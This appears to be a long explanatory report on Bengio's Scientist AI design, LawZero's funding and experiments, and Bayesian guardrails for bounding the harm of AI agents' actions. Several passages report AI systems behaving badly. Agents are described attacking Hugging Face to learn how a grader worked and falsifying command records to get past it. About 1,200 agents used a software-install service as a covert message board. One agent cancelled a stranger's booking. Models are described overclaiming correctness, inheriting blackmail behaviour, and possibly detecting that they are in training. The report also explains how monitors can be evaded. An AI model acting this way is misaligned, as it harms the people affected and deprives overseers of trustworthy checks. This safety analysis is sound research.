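The variety of training tasks could explain the difference. Suppose a model gets 100,000 rewarded attempts spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced at most 10,000 times, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced up to 100,000 times. With 1,000 kinds, the maximum for each trick falls to 100, but the maximum for the general habit doesn't change. According to Lambert, large training runs now use about a million environments.

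*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns this kind of reasoning into a mathematical framework. Their Trait Selection Decomposition measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several models and training methods. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* shows a similar result in a simplified model, where enough variety in the tasks can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start.

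Careful reasoning and honest effort to do what the user asked also work across many tasks, so task variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over them. Reward-seeking does better where graders make mistakes, because only a model that tracks the grader benefits from those mistakes. Stated confidence is an obvious place for this to happen. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments in which language models learned shortcuts such as overclaiming that their answers were correct. In some experiments, a model's normal score stayed the same or improved as a shortcut became more common.

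A developer who wanted a plain predictor could skip reinforcement learning, but the model might still pick up its effects from the training text. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from another model's written answers without undergoing reinforcement learning itself. Its odd traits included confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a highly contrived scenario. Removing some small sets of prompts from the training data didn't get rid of these two traits, but having a different model answer those prompts did. A model trained only to imitate can therefore inherit habits from the AI it imitates, and more of the text available for training now comes from AI.

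## The Scientist AI design of 2025

Bengio and colleagues based their February 2025 design on the idea that a system might avoid inheriting the habits of whoever produced its training data if it explained the data instead of imitating it. A world model generates theories about what caused the data, and an inference machine uses these theories to answer questions.

Suppose the salmon at a fish farm are dying, and the owner is considering a chemical bath that kills sea lice, a common parasite. The world model might generate one theory that lice are killing the fish and another that the fish have damaged gills, in which case the bath could kill them. The inference machine would use both theories to estimate the chance that the bath kills the fish.

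### What the two parts do

Each theory is a set of statements linked by cause and effect, in ordinary or formal language. Some of the statements describe things that nobody has observed, such as the state of the gills. A theory includes these latent variables because they help explain what people did observe. If the farm's vet writes that the fish have lice, the data establish only that the vet wrote this. Whether the fish have lice is another latent variable. The 2026 version of the design puts much more emphasis on this distinction between what someone wrote and what is true.

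The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and gives the probability that the answer is true. Scientist AI should give "the gills are damaged" and "the fish have gill damage" the same probability, since they are true in the same circumstances. A language model has to divide its probability between the two wordings, because only one of them can come next in a text. The inference machine keeps no memory of earlier questions, which makes it harder for a plan to continue from one question to the next.

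With perfect training, each question would have only one correct probability, except for questions that contradict themselves. Bengio and colleagues consider this important for safety because the system then cannot choose an answer for the effects that answer would have. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X, so it becomes 0/0 if X is impossible. If the owner asks whether the fish will survive a day that is both warmer and colder than 15°C, every answer fits the training objective equally well. The design therefore rejects contradictory questions, and may also reject very improbable ones if a wrong answer could do harm.

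### Averaging over theories

The design gives a theory more weight if it makes the observed data likely and if it is short. The proposal describes this without equations, but in symbols the weight of a theory T, given the data D, is

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L(T)).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and L(T) is the length of the theory in bits. Each extra bit halves the theory's prior, which is its weight before the system takes the data into account. The resulting weights are the Bayesian posterior over theories.

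To answer a question X, the system averages what all the theories predict, using these weights:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D).

The sum runs over every possible theory. This form assumes that the question itself gives no evidence about which theory is right.

Suppose the lice theory and the gill theory are equally long and explain the deaths equally well, so each has a weight of 50%. The bath has a 2% chance of killing the fish if the lice theory is right and a 90% chance if the gill theory is right. The average is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 90% = 46%.

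A system that committed to one theory would answer either 2% or 90%. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary training often produces such overconfidence, because a network that assigns all the probability to one good explanation fits the data as well as one that spreads it over several. If the owner would accept a 10% risk, a system that happened to choose the lice theory would recommend the bath. The table shows the average penalties over many such cases, assuming each theory is right half the time.

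| Answer | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (commits to lice) | 0.44 | 1.81 |
| 90% (commits to gills) | 0.44 | 1.29 |
| 46% (averages) | 0.25 | 0.69 |

New evidence changes the weights. If the vet examines a fish and finds healthy gills, and this result is three times as likely under the lice theory, the weights become 75% for the lice theory and 25% for the other. The estimated risk falls to 24%, which is still too high for the owner. A single theory that put the risk at 46% would give the same first answer, but examining the gills might not change its estimate. The individual theories therefore contain information that the average leaves out.

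### Replacing the sum with a neural network

Nobody can calculate this average exactly for realistic questions. Estimating how likely fish are to die if they have a certain disease is fairly easy. Working backwards from dead fish to the disease is much harder, because the system has to consider every other possible cause and everything the question leaves unstated. If 50 unstated yes-or-no facts matter, they can combine in about 1.1 quadrillion ways. There are also infinitely many possible theories, because the design doesn't limit their length.

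Bengio and colleagues therefore want to train a neural network to estimate the result. They call this amortized inference because most of the calculation happens once, during training, and each answer then takes little computation. The world model can supply the training examples. It might generate thousands of imaginary fish farms where the cause of the fish deaths is known, and the inference machine would learn to work back from the symptoms to the cause.

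They separate the world model from the inference machine because, they argue, describing how something works usually takes much less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. With those rules, AlphaGo could generate as many practice games as it needed. With a good world model, Scientist AI could likewise practise on situations that are rare in real data, and its developers could keep improving the inference machine by spending more on computing instead of collecting more text.

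However, Go's rules are known exactly, while Scientist AI has to learn its world model from data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has generally been less successful when the model has to be learned. If the imaginary fish farms leave out something that matters at real ones, more practice on them won't fix the problem.

### How GFlowNets sample theories

The world model needs a way to find theories and choose among them in proportion to their weight. Bengio and colleagues suggest generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which build an object in steps and are trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its score. Here the object is a theory, and its score is its prior probability multiplied by the probability it assigns to the data.

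Suppose the gill theory comes in two versions, one with algae as the cause and one with an amoeba. The lice theory has a score of 5, the algae theory 4 and the amoeba theory 1. The GFlowNet first chooses between lice and gills. Since the two gill theories have a combined score of 5, it chooses each branch half the time. If it chooses gills, it then chooses algae four times out of five.

| Theory | Score | First choice | Second choice | Chance of producing it |
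|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lice | 5 | 1/2 | none | 50% |
| Gills damaged by algae | 4 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 40% |
| Gills damaged by an amoeba | 1 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 10% |

A system trained to maximise the score would produce the lice theory every time and put the risk at 2%. The GFlowNet keeps all three theories, so it still gives an average of 46%.

The name comes from comparing these scores to water flowing through branching pipes. The network estimates how much water passes through each unfinished theory. One common form of training penalizes the network if the flow into an unfinished theory differs from the flow out, or if the flow into a finished theory differs from its score. If the penalty is zero everywhere, the network produces each finished theory with exactly the right probability. It can learn to do this by scoring one theory at a time, without adding up the scores of all possible theories.

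A trained GFlowNet could estimate the risk by producing many theories and averaging their predictions. With 100 theories, the estimate would typically be within four or five points of 46%. But a theory with a weight of one in 10,000 would be missing from 99% of such samples, even if it predicted a catastrophe. The inference machine might do better, since it can learn from far more theories during training than anyone could sample for each question.

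### Explanations and quick answers

Because the theories consist of statements, the system can show them to a person. The fish farmer could ask why the risk is so high and learn that the gills may be damaged. The farmer could then ask why this is plausible, and then why algae would have grown this year. Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for short theories to favour simple causes that people can understand.

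The system can also estimate the probability that an entire explanation is true by multiplying the probability of each step given the steps before it. Five steps with a probability of 95% each give about 77%, and 20 such steps give about 36%. A long argument can therefore be unlikely even if every step looks convincing. Ordinary language models also write out their reasoning, but Bengio and colleagues say that nothing forces the steps to be coherent in this sense.

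But they admit that the quick answer to a question "will generally remain uninterpretable" and will often be more precise than the explanation. They compare the system to a physicist, who can explain why water flows as it does but judges a splash by intuition. In Scientist AI, the theories come from the world model and the quick answer comes from the inference machine, which is a neural network much like any other. The farmer might get a sensible explanation of gill disease and a figure of 46% that the network produced without using that explanation.

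The system could narrow this gap by writing an explanation first and using it to work out the answer. Bengio and colleagues propose training it to look for short explanations that make the answer less uncertain. A neural network would still turn the explanation into a probability, so developers would need to test whether the explanation affects that probability. For example, they could replace "the gills are damaged" with "the gills are healthy" and check that the estimated risk falls. A theory may also be partly opaque, since the world model can use a formula with many fitted numbers if it finds nothing simpler.

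### Where the approximation can fail

The world model might never find the right theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for every mountain on Earth with poor eyesight and an altimeter. The searcher can measure the height of any spot they visit and guess where other mountains are, but can't be sure of having found them all. If the world model's theories left out gill damage, it would put the risk at 2%, and the answer wouldn't reveal the omission.

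They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that it at least doesn't miss those. This would probably help at the fish farm, but less with a kind of disaster that nobody has imagined. They consider smaller errors, such as finding roughly the right theory but getting the details wrong, easier to handle. Developers can estimate the size of these errors and put a margin around each answer.

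The weights also depend on the language the system writes its theories in. The gill theory is shorter in a language that has a single word for gill disease than in one that needs a long description. The next table shows how much a ten-bit difference in length would affect the weights if both theories still explained the data equally well.

| Length of the theories | Weight of the gill theory | Estimated risk |
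|---|---|---|
| Gill theory ten bits longer | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Same length | 50% | 46% |
| Lice theory ten bits longer | 99.9% | 89.9% |

Ten independent observations, each twice as likely under the longer theory, would cancel this difference. The choice of language therefore matters less as evidence builds up, but a system that has to judge an unprecedented danger may have little relevant evidence. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to choose the language.

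Limited computing power can also distort the weights. To score a theory, the system has to estimate how likely the data would be if the theory were true, and it may underestimate this if the theory is hard to calculate with. Bengio and colleagues point out that this can be useful. Quantum physics applies to a salmon, but nobody can use it to predict when the salmon will die, so a practical system should rely on biology. However, a correct theory in which harm follows from a long chain of events could lose weight for the same reason.

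Another danger of searching a learned model for the best option is that the search may find what Bengio and colleagues call "false treasures", which look excellent in the model but not in reality. Suppose the model greatly overrates one fish medicine in 1,000. A medicine picked at random probably won't be one of them, but a program that searches 10,000 medicines for the best one will encounter about ten and almost certainly choose one of those. Averaging over theories should help, because a medicine would then have to look good under most of them. It won't help if all the theories share the same error, and Bengio and colleagues say this part of the design needs more research.

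They also acknowledge that researchers had tested these methods only on theories about particular domains, and that these theories were short enough for networks much smaller than the leading AI models to generate. Researchers had also used GFlowNet training on language models, for example to sample different lines of reasoning that lead to an answer. This is a step towards larger systems, but a line of reasoning about one question is much simpler than a theory of how the world works.

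Bengio and colleagues hope to overcome many of these problems with more computing power, since the design approaches the correct probabilities as training improves. They say current AI systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power. But a guarantee that assumes unlimited computing power doesn't limit how wrong a real system can be. The GFlowNet might have a penalty close to zero on every theory it has tried and still have missed the most important one.

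### Whether the design would stay non-agentic

Some objections would apply even if the approximation worked well. One is that the line between agents and non-agents is less sharp than the proposal suggests. By the proposal's definition, a classifier that only grades chess moves has no goal of winning. But someone can turn it into a chess player by always playing the move it grades highest.

The classifier's answers can have harmful effects, but unlike an agent, it doesn't change its answers to bring about particular effects. Suppose the fish farmer plans to do the opposite of whatever the AI recommends. An agent whose goal was to get the farmer to use the bath would recommend against it if it detected this plan. A predictor trained only to be accurate would give 46% whether or not it detected the plan.

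Training can also favour agency to different degrees. Rewarding a system for a company's share price over several years would favour it very strongly. Current reinforcement learning on shorter tasks should favour it less, and scoring answers against fixed data less still. That last method makes an accidental agent less likely, but doesn't rule one out. If Scientist AI needs much more computing power to become equally capable, the extra training might give agency more chances to develop. Finding out which effect is larger would probably take experiments.

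A good enough world model would probably include theories about itself, especially if its data contained papers about Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the system out of questions, or asking about a world where its answers have no effect. As with the counterfactual oracle, this can make the answers less accurate for the world where people do read them.

A theory might even contain a hidden agenda, such as explaining all the existing data but making false predictions about a future question if these would help an AI gain power. Bengio and colleagues reply that the agenda would make the theory longer. Ten extra bits would cut its prior by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a detailed plan would need many more. The plan would also use computing power that the system needs for its predictions. This is a good argument against adding an agenda to a theory that already works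 without one. It is less convincing if the shortest explanation of the data already includes an agent. Bengio and colleagues say the threat needs more research.

### Whether it could learn and answer well enough

Another objection is that a system that never acts can't work out what causes what. Fish may die more often when they have many lice, but warm water could be causing both. No amount of data on lice and deaths alone can settle this without further assumptions. Scientists usually settle such questions by intervening, for example by removing the lice and seeing whether the fish recover.

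Scientist AI would have other ways to learn about causes. It could use the fact that causes come before their effects, and its data would include many reports of experiments and people's explanations of them. It could also recommend new experiments for people to carry out. Bengio and colleagues want it to favour experiments with a high expected information gain, which measures how much a result should reduce uncertainty about the theories.

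For two equally likely theories, the uncertainty is one bit. If a gill examination gives the right answer 90% of the time whichever theory is true, its expected information gain is

1 + 0.9 log₂(0.9) + 0.1 log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits.

Weighing the fish would not help choose between the two theories if both predicted the same weight. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio added that the system could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. He accepted that a system choosing experiments for their information gain would be an agent built on top of the predictor, and would need a guardrail to reject harmful experiments.

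Questions in ordinary language can also be ambiguous, and an ambiguous question may not have one correct probability. If someone asks whether a medicine is safe, the system might give equal weight to two meanings, safe for adults and safe for babies. If the probabilities are 99% for adults and 40% for babies, the average is 69.5%, which is wrong for both. Bengio argues that ambiguity will tend to make answers less certain, so a safety check will probably reject the request. That caution is sensible for a guardrail, but a doctor would be better served if the system asked which patients the question was about.

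The design might also be safe but too weak for developers to want. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, assessed seven approaches to AI safety against seven ways they could fail. They judged that Scientist AI avoids four of these, including deceptive alignment. But they expected it to be substantially less capable than ordinary language models for the foreseeable future, which would give developers a strong reason not to use it. Their favourable ratings also depend on the design working as intended. They reason that deceptive alignment requires agency, so Scientist AI avoids it only if it really isn't an agent.

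Bengio expects the opposite on capability. He told 80,000 Hours that more structured reasoning could give Scientist AI an advantage, and that systems that learn about causes cope better when conditions change. For example, a system that had learned only that deaths follow high lice counts might fail at a farm with colder water. He also expects training costs to be similar, because Scientist AI could use the same kinds of neural network as current models and change only how the data is prepared and the training objective. Dung and Mai were judging the less familiar 2025 plan, while Bengio now describes something closer to ordinary pretraining. Comparing two models of the same size would give much better evidence than either prediction.

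### LawZero's money and experiments

Dung and Mai suggested that publicly funded projects might be better able than private companies to build such a system, since they face less commercial pressure. LawZero has since moved in this direction. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* gives the initial sum as US$30 million, about the same amount if the first figure is in Canadian dollars. LawZero later received a large grant from the Gates Foundation, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy.

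Governments then offered much more funding. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) described LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation between the two countries. On September 16, 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the two governments had committed up to C$300 million. Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reported that the money would help set up a Berlin office and a partnership for computing power in Canada.

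Bengio had said before this announcement that hundreds of millions of dollars would be enough for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. He hopes that good results from smaller models will persuade companies or governments to pay for a large one. In the interview he described two kinds of experiment that LawZero wanted to run:

- It would train models with fewer than ten billion adjustable numbers from scratch, and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data.
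- It would take a larger pretrained model, continue its training with the Scientist AI method, and measure whether it became less deceptive as training went on.

The second approach is much cheaper and would produce a more capable model. But it starts from a network that has already learned to imitate people, so it would lose the mathematical guarantees that Bengio hopes to get by training from scratch.

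Bengio said that most of the open models LawZero tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on anything. He suspects their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A lower score after Scientist AI training therefore wouldn't necessarily mean the method had made a model less capable, so LawZero needs a better test of ability.

Some of LawZero's published experiments study existing language models instead of a Scientist AI prototype. In one study on LawZero's research page, researchers set some of a model's activations to zero, or added random noise to them, while it read a particular sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes zero out activations during training, so the researchers discuss whether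 a model could use such signs to detect that it is in training. Such a model might behave well in training and differently afterwards.

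## Estimating the harm of another AI's actions

LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first to check the actions of other companies' agents. According to Be Giant, it would serve as a guardrail for systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a non-agentic system is enough for this, because stopping a bad action requires only a prediction of the harm it could cause.

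Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's computers plans to install a security patch, and the hospital has a rule that nothing may interrupt the patient alarms. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail that would first work out what the rule could plausibly mean, including whether a one-second interruption counts. It would then estimate the probability that the patch breaks the rule under at least one of these meanings, and reject the patch if that probability is too high.

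In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues looked for a mathematical upper limit on the risk of harm from an AI's actions that holds even though nobody knows which theory of the world is right.

### Why an average can hide the danger

In one thought experiment, a committee of wise people hold different theories that all fit the evidence equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous and the correct member is in the minority, the vote gives the wrong answer. It is safer to use the highest estimate of harm from any member, because the true risk can't be higher than that. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so a practical rule also has to consider how plausible each one is.

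In the hospital, three theories might fit what the guardrail knows about the patch.

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm if the theory is true | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible: the patch works with everything | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Slowdown: the patch slows the network | 8% | 3% | 0.24% |
| Conflict: the patch clashes with the alarm software | 2% | 60% | 1.20% |

Adding up the last column gives the Bayesian average, a risk of about 1.5%. If the threshold is 5%, the guardrail allows the patch, even though the real risk is 60% if the conflict theory is true.

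The average is calculated correctly, and if the weights are accurate, about 1.5% of patches like this one will cause harm. But the average becomes a poor guide when the true theory has little weight because the evidence for it isn't available yet.

### Two cautious bounds

The simpler of the two cautious rules in the 2024 paper finds the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm, then uses that theory's estimate of the risk. In this example, that is the conflict theory, so the guardrail puts the risk at 60% and blocks the patch.

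Bengio and colleagues prove that, given enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk. The true theory eventually gets the highest weight, so another theory can match or exceed its product of weight and predicted harm only by predicting more harm. Choosing that other theory therefore overestimates the risk.

The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, like rolls of the same die. The true theory must also be on the list with a prior probability above zero, and no two theories may make identical predictions about the observations. Even then, the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough. If the conflict theory were true but had a weight of only 0.1%, its product would be 0.06%, less than the slowdown theory's 0.24%. The guardrail would then use the slowdown theory's estimate of 3% and allow the patch.

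An agent's observations usually aren't independent, since its actions affect what it sees later. For this case, the paper proposes ranking the theories from most to least plausible and keeping each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimated risk is the highest that any of the remaining theories predicts.

| α | Theories on the shortlist | Estimated risk | Decision at a 5% threshold |
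|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Compatible | 0.1% | Allow |
| 5% | Compatible, slowdown | 3% | Allow |
| 1% | All three | 60% | Block |

The guarantee depends on how small α is. Under the true theory, the chance that its own weight ever falls below a fraction δ of its prior is at most δ. So if α is less than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the shortlist and the estimate is not too low at any step or for any action. For example, if the true theory's prior is 10% and the hospital wants to be 95% sure, α must be below 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%.

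But nobody knows the true theory's prior, because nobody knows which theory is true. If a million theories started out equally plausible, α would have to be below one in 20 million, and the shortlist could become enormous. If the true theory isn't on the list, the guarantee doesn't apply. Finding the shortlist is also much harder than estimating the weights, and Scientist AI can only approximate even those.

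### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see, and a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determines which features pay. Each possible list is a theory, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start. Each payout also includes random noise.

If a payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The limit is about the average payout expected from the best lever, so the agent's pursuit of high payouts conflicts with its safety, much as the pursuit of profit can. A game lasts up to 25 turns, and the guardrail can forbid levers on each turn. If it forbids all of them, the game ends early.

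They ran 10,000 games and compared the two cautious rules with a plain average and with a "cheating" guardrail that knew the true theory:

- The cheating guardrail prevented nearly all explosions when the threshold was strict enough, but not when it allowed a 10% risk per turn. Taking that risk on all 25 turns gives a 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93% chance of an explosion.
- The average prevented every explosion at strict thresholds. At looser ones it allowed many, and the agent generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.
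- The shortlist rule rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, so explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost everything, and the agent earned little. In between, it did about as well as the average, sometimes a bit better and sometimes a bit worse.
- The product rule was about as cautious as the shortlist rule with a low α, although the game broke its assumption of independent data.

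In this game, the cautious rules had no clear advantage over a plain average with a strict threshold. But the game suits the average unusually well. The researchers drew the hidden list at random from the same 1,024 possibilities that the guardrail started with, so its prior was exactly right. The cautious rules should help most when the prior gives too little weight to the truth, which this game doesn't test.

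The shortlist rule overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees. But with a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, and most of the overestimates came from less dangerous levers. A guardrail can therefore overestimate risk often and still underestimate it for the most dangerous actions.

### The harmless actions it would block

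Suppose the hospital's agent proposes 1,000 patches like the one above, and the guardrail's weights are accurate. Installing them all would cause about 15 incidents. With α at 1%, the shortlist rule blocks all 1,000, including about 985 that would have done no harm. Blocking them all is worthwhile only if an incident is more than about 65 times as bad as going without a patch.

Adding theories tends to make the problem worse, because a single plausible theory that predicts harm is enough to block an action. More data won't always rule out such theories. For example, the theory that patches are safe only until next Tuesday fits every record up to Monday. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent, but they leave open how to limit the downsides of excessive caution.

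In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues recommend an even stricter threshold when the neural network's risk estimate is uncertain. If the network estimates a 3% risk but could be wrong by four percentage points, the hospital should assume the risk could be as high as 7% and block the patch.

Blocking an action can also be the more dangerous choice. If an unpatched computer has a 4% chance of a break-in that stops the alarms, refusing a patch with an average risk of 1.5% makes the patients less safe. In the 2026 version of the design, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and they accept that situations where it isn't need a separate analysis. An agent blocked in the middle of a task also needs a safe action to fall back on.

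Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe several alternatives to outright blocking. The software around the agent could add restrictions, ask for a revised plan or refer the decision to a person. These alternatives make a false alarm less disruptive, but someone who receives 985 false alarms for every 15 real ones may start approving patches without reviewing them.

### What counts as harm

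The 2024 bounds treat harm as a yes-or-no event that someone else must define. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that writing a mathematical formula for harm is essentially impossible wherever people and society are involved. He would describe the harm in ordinary language and have the system weight each possible meaning. Ambiguity should then make the guardrail more likely to reject an action.

This works only if the harmful meaning gets enough weight. At a threshold of 5%, a meaning with a weight of 3% can't block an action by itself, even if the action would certainly be harmful under that meaning. The three-step version avoids this problem by checking whether the action breaks the rule under any plausible meaning, but it will cause more false alarms.

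Lu and Bengio describe an incident that shows how hard it is to decide which harms a guardrail should block. An Australian man was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The man told it to undo this at once, but it couldn't. A guardrail that blocked only actions causing death or large financial loss would have allowed the cancellation. One that blocked any action causing a loss to another person might also block ordinary bookings, since taking the last place in a class denies it to someone else.

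Bengio and colleagues call choosing which events count as harmful a "very difficult normative question" and don't try to settle it. They add that a definition that holds up against a system searching for gaps in it would arguably solve the alignment problem. They think an imperfect definition is enough for their own safety argument, in which the Predictor checks its own answers. An outside agent is a harder case because it may well search for gaps.

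The guardrail also has to distinguish actual harm from recorded harm. In the hospital, one theory might count an interruption whenever the alarms stop, and another only when the log shows that they stopped. While the log works, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data can't show which is right. An agent could then avoid harm under the log-based theory by editing the log, much as the thief in the vault example fooled the camera. Bengio and colleagues show that if α is small enough, the shortlist rule will very probably keep both theories until the log first fails. If the true theory counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

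### Rare disasters and small steps

Checking the guardrail's estimates is hardest for the worst harms, because they are rare. If the guardrail estimates a 0.01% risk of disaster per action and the real risk is 1%, there is a 37% chance of 100 actions in a row without a disaster. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million per action takes about three million actions without a disaster, and these must resemble future actions.

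A theory can predict a kind of harm that has never happened. For example, the guardrail might learn how the alarm software uses memory and predict that a patch would crash it. This makes the guardrail more useful against new dangers, but there are no past crashes of this kind to check its probability against.

Small risks also add up across actions, as they do when people split work for a predictor into many requests. The hospital therefore needs to limit the total risk over the whole period as well as the risk of each action.

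Some steps are harmless individually but harmful in combination. An agent might copy patient records to a temporary folder, give the folder a web address and later remove its password. To catch this, a guardrail has to consider the earlier steps, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes one that analyses another system's history along with its current action.

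Even one agent's full history may not be enough to estimate the harm of its actions. Lu and Bengio recount a 2026 cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately but used a shared service for installing software as a message board. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided tasks among themselves. A guardrail that checked each agent separately could have missed what they were doing together.

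### A guardrail weaker than the agent

Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that Bengio requires a safeguard to be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. A weaker predictor might read the hospital's patch and miss a flaw that the agent had hidden in it. Its estimate of 0.1% could still be honest, and well calibrated on ordinary patches.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent trained by reinforcement learning could also find loopholes in the guardrail if it had data on which actions the guardrail had rejected. He called the completely adversarial case "hopeless" because there will always be some way around a guardrail.

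The behavior of OpenAI's agents is some evidence that this worry is realistic. They had found a shortcut to the test's answers and believed that an automatic grader would look through their activity records and reject answers obtained that way. According to Lu and Bengio, roughly 700 agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked and make their results look legitimate. The agents also developed ways to make a record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale. The incident shows agents putting a lot of effort into getting past a check they expected, but not that they could have fooled a good guardrail, because the grader never checked the records.

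One possible defence is for the guardrail to reject any action for which its estimate of harm is too uncertain. Lu and Bengio also suggest a silent monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, which would make it harder for the agent to learn how the monitor reacts. Bengio's preferred solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together as one neural network, so that training doesn't push the agent towards actions for which the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. But LawZero can't do this for Claude or Gemini, because other companies train them, so the solution doesn't cover LawZero's first planned use.

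Bengio agreed with his interviewer that building a monitor as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double the computing needed, though he thinks a guardrail might need less because it specialises in predicting harm. This may be true for familiar dangers, but predicting the harm from a stronger agent's new plan could require understanding the plan almost as well as the agent does.

Bengio thinks companies' current monitors have one of two weaknesses. A small network may not be capable enough, and a full-sized language model may not be honest enough, because its developers trained it as an agent too. He compares the language model to a prison guard who might be corrupt. A Scientist AI guardrail is supposed to be both capable and honest, but it would have to match leading agents developed with far more money and computing power.

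### What exists by late 2026

Guardrails based on ordinary language models already exist. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes one that reads the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed action, then allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it gives the agent a short explanation, and the agent proposes another. This feedback can help the agent complete a useful task after a false alarm, but it could also help a hostile agent learn which actions the guardrail allows. The guardrail gives a label instead of a probability, so there is no stated confidence to check for calibration.

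The 2025 proposal was to start in a similar way, by training existing language models to estimate risks and give short explanations. A full Scientist AI would replace them later. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported in July that LawZero had about 40 staff and was working towards a tool to attach to existing models, but hadn't decided what it would eventually sell.

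That month LawZero called Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced systems, although it was still proposing experiments to test the design's assumptions. In late November, LawZero's research page listed no test of a guardrail. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Bengio expects the earliest version to be too rough to meet the conditions of his mathematical guarantees, but he thinks companies could still add it to their existing monitors to gain some time.

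## The 2026 safety argument for Scientist AI

A guardrail's estimates of harm are unreliable if the underlying model biases its answers to serve a goal of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero released in July 2026, Bengio and colleagues argue that developers can train a model, which they call the Predictor, that avoids this bias. Their argument depends on how developers prepare the training data and what they reward during training. It ends with a theorem that puts an upper bound on the chance of accidentally producing a dangerous Predictor.

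### Recording who said what

If the internet were flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat", a language model trained on it would learn to write that sentence too. Fornasiere and colleagues note that every extra copy would make the problem harder to fix. LawZero's answer is to convert the data before training, a step it calls contextualization. Every piece of data becomes one of two kinds of record:

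- A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven theorem.
- A communication act is a record that a named source said something at a certain place and time. It leaves open whether the source was right.

For example, the Flat Earth Society claims in its list of frequently asked questions that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s². The training data would contain the statement that the society claimed this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. A thousand more such records would teach the Predictor about people who believe in a flat Earth, but needn't make a flat Earth any more probable.

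Most text, including the claims in scientific papers, becomes communication acts. This also works for text that is neither true nor false. "Hello!", for example, becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which is a claim about the world. If a hostile web page contains "ignore all previous instructions", the Predictor gets only a record that someone wrote those words.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a fact. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, though scientists inferred this from many studies rather than measuring it directly. That example is harmless because the statement is true. But if a false statement were classed as factual, the Predictor would treat it as certain, so an attacker would have good reason to target the sorting step. Bengio and colleagues say what contextualization must achieve but don't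 give a finished algorithm for it.

### Inferring whether a claim is true

If a town council writes that its river is clean enough to swim in, the truth of that claim is a latent variable. The design requires the system to consider, for every claim, that somebody may have made it because it is true.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work. We assume that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once we know the state of the river.

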